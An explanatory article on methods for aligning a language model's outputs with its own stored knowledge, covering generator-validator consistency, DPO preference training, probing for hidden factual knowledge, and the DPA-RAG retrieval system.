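# Self-alignment of a language model's internal knowledge biases

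## What it means to align a model with its own knowledge

Self-alignment methods train a language model on data whose labels come from the model's own judgements or behaviour. They address errors that the model can recognise when asked. For example, a model may write a short biography with a false date of birth, then answer that the date is false when a user asks about it in a new prompt. The model has not changed between the two replies, and no document has supplied the correction. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2024) uses biographies to illustrate this gap between what it calls "knowing" and "telling". "Alignment" here means agreement between a model's output and its own knowledge, which is narrower than agreement with human values.

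A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights, the numerical values set by training, when the prompt contains no document to read from. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which the prompt supplies. The same model can act as both generator and validator. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) defines these roles through paired prompts. The generator prompt asks an open question, and the validator prompt shows the model its free-form answer and asks it to judge that answer. Each role can fail separately. In an example from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), the generator fails if it names London as the capital of France. The validator fails if it rejects the statement that the capital is Paris or accepts the statement that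 it is London.

A knowledge bias is a model's systematic tendency to state, trust or ignore information in a way that departs from the knowledge that tests can show it has. An error that occurs in one sample out of fifty is not systematic, so it is not a knowledge bias. Nor is a false birth date if the correct date never appeared in the training data, because the model has no knowledge for its answer to depart from, and training on its own judgements cannot supply the missing fact. The definition also presupposes some way of eliciting hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model has stored but fails to state. Knowledge biases appear as three mismatches: between an answer and the model's later judgement of it, among the model's own rankings of possible answers, and between its memory and a retrieved document.

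### Answers, judgements and rankings

The false birth date is a mismatch between an answer and a later judgement, which alone does not establish which of the two is wrong. Li and colleagues begin with a case from September 2023 in which ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when given the equation 7+8=15. A training method that always treated the later judgement as correct would have pushed the model away from a correct answer.

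A model is often likely to be better at checking an answer than at producing one, for reasons that depend on the type of question. For many mathematical problems, verifying a solution takes less work than finding one. Davidson and colleagues call this a computational gap. They distinguish it from the factual gap, which applies to questions such as a birth date, where there is nothing to compute. The model has to recognise the date, much as a person may pick a name from a list without being able to recall it unprompted. They also note that a verdict is a choice among a few tokens (the word fragments that a model outputs), whereas an answer is a sequence in which each further token adds difficulty. However, a model that rejects a false date may be unable to supply the true one, which limits the use of recognition in training.

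Comparing one answer with one verdict also leaves out the other answers to which the model assigns some probability. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the mismatch over a set of candidate answers. Each candidate receives a generator score, which is the log-odds that the answer follows the question, and a validator score, which is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" when a prompt proposes that answer. (The log-odds of an event is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it occurs to the probability that it does not.) In a consistent model, the two scores rise and fall together across all candidates, but they can diverge in practice. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, assigns "yes" a higher probability than "no" when a prompt asks whether poodles are mammals, yet "mammal" ranks only 554th among the test examples as a continuation of "A poodle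 is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" is the model's most likely completion for olives, but it answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

Rodriguez and colleagues want agreement across the whole set partly because developers use language models to judge answers that those models would seldom write themselves. The poodle case shows that this criterion is demanding, perhaps too demanding. "Dog" is the natural way to finish that sentence, so a low score for "mammal" reflects English usage more than any error about animals. A generator's probability depends on phrasing and specificity as well as truth, while the validator prompt concerns only truth. Some disagreement between the two rankings is therefore harmless, and training it away may not correct any error.

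Rephrasing a question can be enough to change a model's answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term intra-memory conflict for inconsistencies within parametric knowledge, which show up as these differing answers. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such conflicts mainly to contradictory information in the training data. If that data contained two birth dates for one person, the phrasing of a prompt may determine which one the model gives, and the model then has no single "own knowledge" to be aligned with.

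### Retrieved documents, and internal and external alignment

Many systems supplement a language model's memory with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection for documents related to the question and the system places some of them in the prompt. The retriever commonly turns the question and every document into vectors, lists of numbers that encode their content, and fetches the documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. A reranker, a separate model, may then reorder the results and pass only the top few to the language model. The retriever's score measures similarity of content, so a document about the right person can score highly even if it gives the wrong year.

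This makes room for the mismatch between memory and a document. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Understand What LLM Needs*, the paper that introduced the system DPA-RAG, sort the possibilities by asking a model each question with and without a given document:

| | Right with the document | Wrong with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | Both correct | Unaligned knowledge |
| Wrong from memory | Aligned knowledge | Both incorrect |

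"Unaligned knowledge" describes a document's effect on a particular model. Even a document that contains only true statements counts as unaligned if the model answers correctly without it and wrongly after reading it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar grid, but sorts cases by which source is correct, the document or the model's memory, and describes the generator as an implicit arbiter between them. A good arbiter would follow whichever source is right on each question, whereas a model with a knowledge bias favors one source regardless. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) argues that existing remedies also remain biased toward either context or memory.

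The terms internal and external alignment come from DPA-RAG. Internal alignment changes the generator's own weights so that it uses its memory or its documents better. External alignment changes the components around the generator, for instance by training the reranker to favour documents that help this particular model. If a reranker filters out the misleading page about the birth date, the final answer improves, but the generator remains just as likely to rely on such pages, and a similar one that gets past the filter can mislead it again. Changing the generator's weights can alter that tendency, but risks disturbing whatever else those weights encode.

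Internal alignment in this sense has no special connection with "inner alignment", a term from AI safety research. Inner alignment concerns which goals a trained system pursues and whether they match the objective its developers trained it on. Even if a model correctly reported every birth date it knows, that would not show whether its goals match that objective.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

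To remove a mismatch through training, developers need examples that mark one behaviour as better than another. These are usually preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. For the biography, the prompt might ask for the subject's date of birth. The preferred response would give the date that the labelling procedure favours, and the rejected response would give the other.

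Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. DPO pursues the same objective in one stage. For a single pair, the loss that training tries to make small is

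$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)
$$

and the full loss averages this quantity over all pairs. Its terms are as follows.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its weights.
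- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
- $\rho(y)$ is the first of these two probabilities divided by the second, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This ratio measures how far training has moved a response. A value above 1 means that the response has become more likely, and the logarithm turns that into a positive number.
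- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the procedure holds the model to the reference. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result is the modelled probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$.

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is the objective of the older procedure, which maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under that objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The second assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in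 which the probability that one response is preferred to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Taking the difference cancels the prompt term, which would take too much computation to evaluate, and leaves only the two log-ratios. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint against drift is still implicitly present, through the reference model in the denominators.

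As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives the true birth date a probability of 0.20 and a false one 0.50, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the probability of the true date to 0.30 and lowers that of the false one to 0.40. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.8, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −0.223. Half the difference is 0.314, $\sigma(0.314)$ is 0.578, and the loss falls to 0.548. The weight on this pair also drops, from 0.5 to 0.42, because the method weights each pair by how wrongly the model still orders it.

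The model in this example still gives the false date a higher probability (0.40) than the true one (0.30). DPO rewards raising the true date's probability relative to the false one's, compared with the reference model, so the loss can fall while the false date remains more likely. A given loss also doesn't imply that the true date became more likely. Probabilities of 0.15 for the true date and 0.20 for the false one produce ratios to the reference of 0.75 and 0.4 and the same loss of 0.548, although the true date is less likely than before training. The missing probability has gone to other responses, which may be refusals or other false dates.

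*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) makes this point more generally. The DPO log-ratio, used as a score, can separate correct from incorrect responses even if the probability of the correct ones has grown by no more than a constant factor. If the reference model gave the true date a probability of only 0.001, and training raised it to 0.002 while lowering the false date's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, the loss would be 0.490, lower than in the earlier example. The model would still write the false date 200 times as often as the true one. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers have begun to match its knowledge, so an evaluation has to examine the answers it generates.

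Some self-alignment methods don't use DPO. Li and colleagues fine-tune on the answers and verdicts that agree with each other, and Dong and colleagues train their generator to label a document as helpful or harmful before training it on ordinary question answering. Like DPO, these methods depend on the label.

### Where the labels come from

The DPO loss does not depend on whether the preferred answer is true. If the procedure that builds the pairs marks the false date as preferred, training teaches the model the false date. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that people would supply the preferences. Self-alignment replaces some or all of this human input, and it can do so in several ways.

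| Source of the label | What decides which response is better | Typical way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's judgement | Its verdict on a proposed answer | It endorses a misconception that it also states |
| Agreement among its samples | The answer it gives most often | A frequent error outvotes a rare correct answer |
| Its behaviour, scored against gold labels | A dataset's answer key | The key is wrong, outdated or too narrow |
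| Another model | That model's verdict | The student inherits the other model's errors |
| Retrieved evidence | Support in fetched documents | The search returns a false or irrelevant page |

The model's judgement usually takes the form of a probability. Zhang and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask it to choose "True" or "False", and use the probability it assigns to "True" as a measure of confidence. Calibration is how closely this probability matches the frequency of correct answers. When a method builds pairs from answers to the same prompt, calibration matters less than ranking, because overconfidence that raises every answer's score without changing the ranking doesn't change the pairs. Calibration matters more when a method compares scores across prompts or accepts answers above a fixed threshold.

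Measuring agreement among samples requires no validator. The developer draws many answers to one question and treats the most frequent as the most reliable. Zhang and colleagues object that this measure still relies on the model's ability to generate, which is the ability in doubt. If seven of ten samples contain the false birth date, the developer will treat it as correct, while a separate check might have caught the error. Training on either source adds no information. It only concentrates probability on answers the model already favours, which is called sharpening and helps where the favoured answer is right.

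Gold labels, which are correct answers from outside the model, add information. Dong and colleagues use them to decide whether a document helped or misled the generator. They emphasise that their method avoids the cost of new expert annotation, but it still relies on the dataset's answers to judge the model's behaviour. Evidence from retrieval also adds information, and it can overturn a false belief that the model holds consistently. At that point the model has begun to learn facts it did not know, which is useful but different from getting it to say what it already knows.

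The word "self" can cover several sources of supervision, often within one method. Zhang and colleagues describe their framework as needing neither external knowledge nor human intervention, and the model in training does produce the final truth score for each claim. But GPT-3.5 splits each biography into separate claims and turns the claims into questions. In the stronger version of the method, the developers also first train the model as a judge, using its own sampled answers marked right or wrong against reference answers. The simpler version only prompts the model for a verdict. Two methods called self-alignment may therefore rely on very different amounts of outside help, and an improvement from one is poor evidence for the other unless their labels come from the same kinds of source.

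### Removed, suppressed or moved

A lower error rate after training could reflect any of three different changes in the model. One is removal, which means the bias is absent on new prompts and on measures not used in training. In the birth date example, the model would answer correctly when the question is reworded, judge the old date correctly when a prompt proposes it, and do both for other people's birth dates that were not in the training pairs. Any set of tests is finite, so it can support a claim of removal only for the kinds of cases it covers.

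A bias is suppressed if the output changes but the tendency can return. A rephrased question or later training on something unrelated might bring back the old date. The generator and the validator can also disagree. Davidson and colleagues say a model is in a "multi-verse" state if, after an update, it generates a new answer but, as validator, accepts both the new answer and the old one. Anyone who checked only its generated answers would conclude that the old fact was gone.

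If training reduces one error but increases another, it has only moved the bias. This can easily happen when training closes the gap between what a model generates and what it accepts when checking its answers, because it can do so by changing either one. A model that learns to accept a false date it generated becomes consistent, but it now fails to catch the error. A model can also avoid false dates by leaving dates out, which makes its biographies more accurate but less informative.

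When a model answers with retrieved documents, its overall accuracy can hide changes in which questions it gets right. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly with or without the document, 15 only without it, 15 only with it, and 10 in neither case. Its score with documents is 75. Training then makes the model rely less on the documents, so that it answers 70 correctly with or without the document, 5 only without it, 5 only with it, and 20 in neither case. Its score with documents is still 75, because it now correctly answers ten questions on which documents used to mislead it but misses ten that documents used to help it answer.

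## Measuring what a model knows but does not say

Self-alignment can correct a false birth date only if the model already holds the true one in some form that its answers do not show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of this hidden knowledge language models have. They used a model's output probabilities to score candidate answers, then scored them separately using its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes before the output. In three open models, the hidden-state scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably, with a relative advantage of 40% on average over the best output-based score.

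### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A single answer is a poor test of what a model knows. It can change with the wording of the question, and a correct one can be a lucky guess. Gekhman and colleagues therefore measure knowledge over a whole set of candidate answers, using a scoring function that gives each candidate a number. Their measure, $K$, covers every pair made up of one correct answer and one plausible but incorrect answer:

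$$
K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}
$$

A model is said to have perfect knowledge of a fact when $K$ equals 1, meaning that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Computing $K$ requires gold labels because it compares one ranking with the truth, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues compared a model's two rankings with each other.

If a question has two correct answers (one date written in two ways) and three incorrect ones, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. An output-based score might rank the answers correct, incorrect, incorrect, correct, incorrect. The first correct answer ranks above all three incorrect ones and the second ranks above one, so $K$ is 4/6, or 0.67. If a score from hidden states puts both correct answers first, its $K$ is 1.0, and the relative gap is 0.33/0.67, or 50%. The relative gap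 depends on the starting score, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.56 and a larger rise from 0.60 to 0.84 are both gaps of 40%.

The study tests three external scores, meaning scores based on the model's output. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer after the question, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third is P(True), the prompted true-or-false confidence that Zhang and colleagues also use. The internal score comes from a linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer's hidden state and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. The study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score beats every possible external score by a significant margin. No experiment can try every possible score, so the evidence covers only these three.

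### A thousand attempts at each question

The researchers tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. Each model answered about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on the Wikidata knowledge base. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For every question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more. A different model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the answers against the dataset's. For 64% of questions, the model had not produced the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers by hand.

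The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score in every combination.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidates received these scores:

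| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks these six answers perfectly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5. A system that accepted only answers above that threshold would reject all of them.

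### Whether the probe reads knowledge or adds it

Because the probe learns from gold labels, some of its success could come from the labels instead of the model. To limit this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. They used only training questions that the model answered correctly, and paired its greedy answer with an incorrect one sampled from the same model. If they had included questions that the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows an answer, which does not help to choose between candidates. Halving the training set barely changed the probe's performance.

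These precautions make it implausible that the probe memorised the test facts. The probe is a weighted sum fitted to questions about other products, so it contains no information about who built the B58. That information has to come from the hidden state, and the labels are used to find the weights that extract it.

Shortcuts are harder to exclude. Every positive training example matched the dataset's answer exactly, so the probe could have learned to favour the form in which Wikidata writes names. That would particularly help the answers added by hand. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how strong such cues can be. When small models wrote logical conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This result may not carry over to *Inside-Out*, because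 the small models often failed by writing fragments, a much more obvious fault than naming the wrong company. Still, none of the three external scores in *Inside-Out* controls for this kind of cue.

The probe might also pick up information that any model's hidden states would contain, such as how obscure a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by using either a model's own hidden states or another model's to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. On full test sets the other model's states usually did about as well, partly because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual recall and none for mathematics. The probes were given only the question, so they predicted success and did not rank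 answers. Even so, the factual result is some evidence that hidden states reflect what a particular model remembers.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that a probe alone does not show how the unmodified model uses the information the probe finds. *LUMOS* (2026) objects that studies of model knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training. Without that check, nobody can tell whether Gemma stored the maker of the B58 or inferred it from the word "Volvo" in the question.

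### Why checking can be easier than producing

The most useful result in *Inside-Out* for self-alignment may be that P(True) beat the generation probability every time, since a developer can obtain P(True) without training a probe. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason to expect checking to be easier than generating. They argue that generating a valid response implicitly requires judging the validity of each candidate, so a model that judges badly must also generate badly.

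Their proof turns a base model, one trained only to predict text, into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The classifier labels a response valid if the model's probability of generating it exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Half of the test cases come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Then

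$$
\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta
$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to them.

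The bound comes from adding the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each error it accepts has a generation probability above the threshold $1/|E|$, so the fraction of errors it accepts cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. The valid responses it rejects all lie below the threshold, and their share of the training distribution is at most $\delta$ more than the total probability the model places there. That total consists of errors, which count towards $\text{err}$, and valid responses, which contribute at most $|V|/|E|$. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

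With prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005. If the classifier were wrong in 20% of cases and $\delta$ were 0.01, the model would state a false birthday at least 38% of the time.

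The theorem assumes error-free training data and is not very informative about models with a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small but that later training may not. The theorem's classifier also differs from a self-alignment judge. It applies a threshold to the generation probability, while P(True) comes from a separate prompt. It is also tested on random errors, but a model that judges its own samples must detect the errors it is most likely to generate, such as "BMW". The inequality therefore supports a general asymmetry but does not guarantee that any particular prompted judge is good.

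Judging answers does not help a model with birthdays that never appeared in its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such missing facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

### What a prompted judgement misses

A model prompted to judge itself cannot use all the information that a probe can read. Villuri and colleagues explain that a forced choice between two tokens depends only on the difference between the tokens' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities). The model computes this difference by reading its final hidden state along one fixed direction. Information in an earlier layer or along another direction affects the choice only if the network carries it to that direction in the final hidden state. People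 who train a probe, by contrast, choose the layer and fit the direction with gold labels.

The 40% gap is a poor estimate of what prompted self-alignment can gain, because it is the difference between the probe and P(True), the best external score. The room for improvement is the difference between the generation probability and P(True). In the Volvo example, P(True) raises $K$ from 3/8 to 5/8, but it still scores the wrong answer "BMW Group" above "Volvo", so training on a preference pair built from those scores would reinforce the error. A developer could label the pairs with the probe instead, but the method would then depend on the gold labels used to train the probe.

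Researchers disagree about how much of a model's knowledge prompts cannot elicit. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion followed from stated premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" in all 1,200 cases, although half of the conclusions were invalid. Yet a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the model's logits did so 89% of the time. Most of the information had reached the output, but every score fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8B model, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to less than one percentage point. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits.

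A misplaced threshold cannot explain the *Inside-Out* gap, since shifting every score equally leaves $K$ unchanged. The comparison of rankings is a stronger objection, because the probe's advantage was small even in the 0.6B model. But the logic puzzles included all the necessary facts in the prompt, whereas *Inside-Out* tested recall of obscure facts. On multiple-choice benchmarks, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that hidden states encode both the correct option and the option the model will choose, and that the two diverge. The size of the gap probably depends on the task, and it also depends on the model, since it differs between Llama and Gemma.

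### Answers that sampling does not reach

In 56% of the *Inside-Out* questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure is 7.2% if the correct answer must also have a generation probability below 0.01. Pairs built from a model's samples cannot include an answer that it never samples, which limits self-alignment even with a perfect judge. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% for greedy answers to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

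A model can produce some of these answers if it reasons first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, using questions that included the same four types. They sampled up to 100 answers per question, and at least one was correct more often with reasoning on. This advantage often grew with the number of samples. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think.", its accuracy on EntityQuestions was 55.4%, compared with 45.7% without reasoning. Recalling related facts helped further, but when a model invented those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

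Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar failure of recall in much larger models, without using probes. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know. Models often failed to produce the answers to reversed questions, but in multiple-choice tests they recognised those answers about as well as the answers to direct questions.

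The definitions widen this gap, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The original passage may also contain clues. But if Calderon and colleagues are right that a suitable prompt can elicit much of what looks hidden, developers can use reasoning or richer prompts to add correct answers to the candidates a judge chooses from. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall stored facts more reliably. Its method rewards answers that match gold labels, so the improvement depends on those labels as well as on what the model already stored.

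## DPA-RAG: training the reader and the document ranker in one system

A retrieved document can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly from memory. Dong and colleagues built DPA-RAG in 2024 to make this rarer. They trained both the reranker, which chooses the documents, and the reader, which generates answers from them. The bias they addressed is in which documents influence the reader's answers. Their training does not try to draw out facts that the reader stores but fails to state, which was the problem in *Inside-Out*.

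Using Meta's open model Llama-2-7B as the reader, DPA-RAG correctly answered 56.03% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation scored 50.94%. In an ablation, where the researchers removed parts of the system and measured the score again, the reranker accounted for more of the improvement than the reader's special training.

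### Labelling documents by their effect

For each training question, the retriever fetches 100 Wikipedia passages. Dong and colleagues take the passages at ranks 1, 25, 50 and 100 to include both close and distant matches. The reader answers the question once from memory and once with each passage. The researchers compare every answer with the dataset's and sort each passage into one of four groups: both correct, aligned knowledge (the passage corrects a wrong answer), unaligned knowledge (the passage makes a correct answer wrong) or both incorrect.

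A preliminary test with GPT-3.5 explains the wide spacing, because it showed that a passage's similarity to the question poorly predicted its effect on the answer. Some passages at rank 100 still led GPT-3.5 to the right answer, while several high-ranking ones misled it more often than lower-ranked passages did.

The researchers keep a question only if at least one of its four passages is aligned or unaligned, which leaves about 20% of the training set. They don't use the "both correct" and "both incorrect" labels, because it is hard to tell what a passage with either label contributed.

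These definitions could let a classifier take a shortcut. If the reader answers a question correctly from memory, the question's passages can only be "both correct" or unaligned, so every remaining label is negative. If it answers wrongly from memory, every remaining label is positive. All the labelled passages for one question therefore have the same label, as long as the answer from memory stays the same. A classifier could predict that label by estimating whether the reader knows the answer, without considering the passage. Gekhman and colleagues avoided a similar shortcut by training their probe only on questions that the model answered correctly.

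DPA-RAG enlarges its dataset by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each question in five ways: rephrasing it, making it more complex, splitting it into parts, adding conditions, and converting it into SPARQL, a database query language. A separate model then compares each new question with the original, and DPA-RAG discards those that contradict it, about 20% of the total. The new questions keep the original passages and labels. DPA-RAG does not check whether a passage that misled the reader on the original question also misleads it on the rewritten one.

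Rewriting can also add information to a question. One original question asks which screenwriter with credits for *Evolution* co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The SPARQL version includes the name David Weissman, who is apparently the answer, and the more complex version adds where he met his writing partner. These details may come from the retrieved documents, which GPT-3.5 receives when it rewrites a question.

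"Self-alignment" in DPA-RAG therefore means that the labels come from scoring this particular reader's answers against gold answers. GPT-3.5, however, supplies much of the variety in the questions.

### External alignment: three losses for the reranker

The reranker starts from BGE, an open model that reads a question and a document together and scores how well they match. Dong and colleagues train it with three losses at once. The point-wise loss treats each labelled passage as a separate yes-or-no case:

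$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\big[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]
$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an aligned passage and 0 for an unaligned one, and $p$ is the reranker's estimated probability that the passage is aligned. The loss is small when $p$ is close to $y$.

The pair-wise loss compares passages for the same question, using scores that come partly from the reader. A 7B or 13B reader rates each passage from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale this rating to $r$ and combine it with the retriever's similarity score $s_R$:

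$$
s = 0.8\,r + 0.2\,s_R
$$

For each pair of passages, the one with the higher $s$ is the winner. The loss is $-\log\sigma(z_w - z_l)$, where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the reranker's outputs for the winner and the loser. DPO is based on the same Bradley–Terry form, but applies it to responses instead of documents.

In an invented example, passage A has a rescaled reader rating of 0.8 and a similarity score of 0.6, while passage B's are 0.4 and 0.9. Their combined scores are 0.76 and 0.50, so A ranks higher even though B is more similar to the question. If the reranker outputs 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, the loss is 0.974. If training changes the outputs to 2.0 and 1.0, the loss falls to 0.313.

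The contrastive loss moves a question's vector closer to those of its aligned passages and away from those of passages that belong to other questions in the same training batch. Dong and colleagues intend this to protect the reader from passages that are very similar to the question but misleading. But passages drawn at random from other questions are seldom like this, so the loss gives the reranker few hard examples to learn from.

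The MGDA-UB algorithm sets the weights of the three losses, searching for a balance at which none can be reduced without increasing another. After training, the reranker orders all 100 retrieved passages and sends the top three to the reader.

On Natural Questions, removing the point-wise loss lowered the score by 1.95 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for the contrastive loss and 0.98 for the pair-wise loss. The order was the same on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The pair-wise loss, whose removal had the smallest effect, is the only one that uses the reader's own assessment of a document, so the labels scored against gold answers seem to have been more useful. However, the losses overlap too much for these figures to measure what each would achieve alone.

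### Internal alignment: labelling a document before answering

Before ordinary fine-tuning, the reader goes through what Dong and colleagues call a pre-aligned stage. They place one aligned or unaligned passage at a random position among passages drawn at random from the retrieved documents. The prompt contains the question and the passages, and the reader learns to state whether the passage at a given position is "positive" or "negative" knowledge for answering. For one example, the loss is

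$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(\text{label} \mid \text{question}, \text{passages})
$$

Unlike DPO, this plain likelihood objective uses no reference model or response pairs. Because there are only two possible labels, raising the probability of one tends to lower that of the other, but this stage never contrasts a good answer to the question with a bad one.

The reader then trains on ordinary question answering, with the dataset's answers as targets and documents chosen by the new reranker. It does not label documents in this stage or during testing, so the earlier labeling exercise can help only by changing how it reads them. Mixing the two tasks in one stage instead made performance lower and less stable than ordinary fine-tuning.

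The shortcut in the labels affects this stage too, because the reader could learn to output "negative" whenever it can answer without the document and "positive" whenever it can't. That might still help, since a model that can detect when its own answer is reliable can discount a conflicting document. But this is a different skill from telling good documents from bad ones, and the experiments do not separate the two.

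### What each part contributed

Dong and colleagues report how many points the system lost when they removed each part. Subtracting those losses from the full system's score gives the following Hit@1 results for Llama-2-7B. Hit@1 is the percentage of questions for which the top answer is correct.

| Parts included | Natural Questions | Gain over neither | TriviaQA | Gain over neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
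| Neither | 51.91 | | 65.50 | |
| Pre-aligned stage only (internal) | 52.80 | 0.89 | 66.52 | 1.02 |
| Trained reranker only (external) | 54.31 | 2.40 | 67.95 | 2.45 |
| Both | 56.03 | 4.12 | 70.16 | 4.66 |

The reranker contributes more than twice as much as the pre-aligned stage on both datasets. An appendix to the paper states that internal alignment has more potential than external alignment on TriviaQA, but these figures show the opposite.

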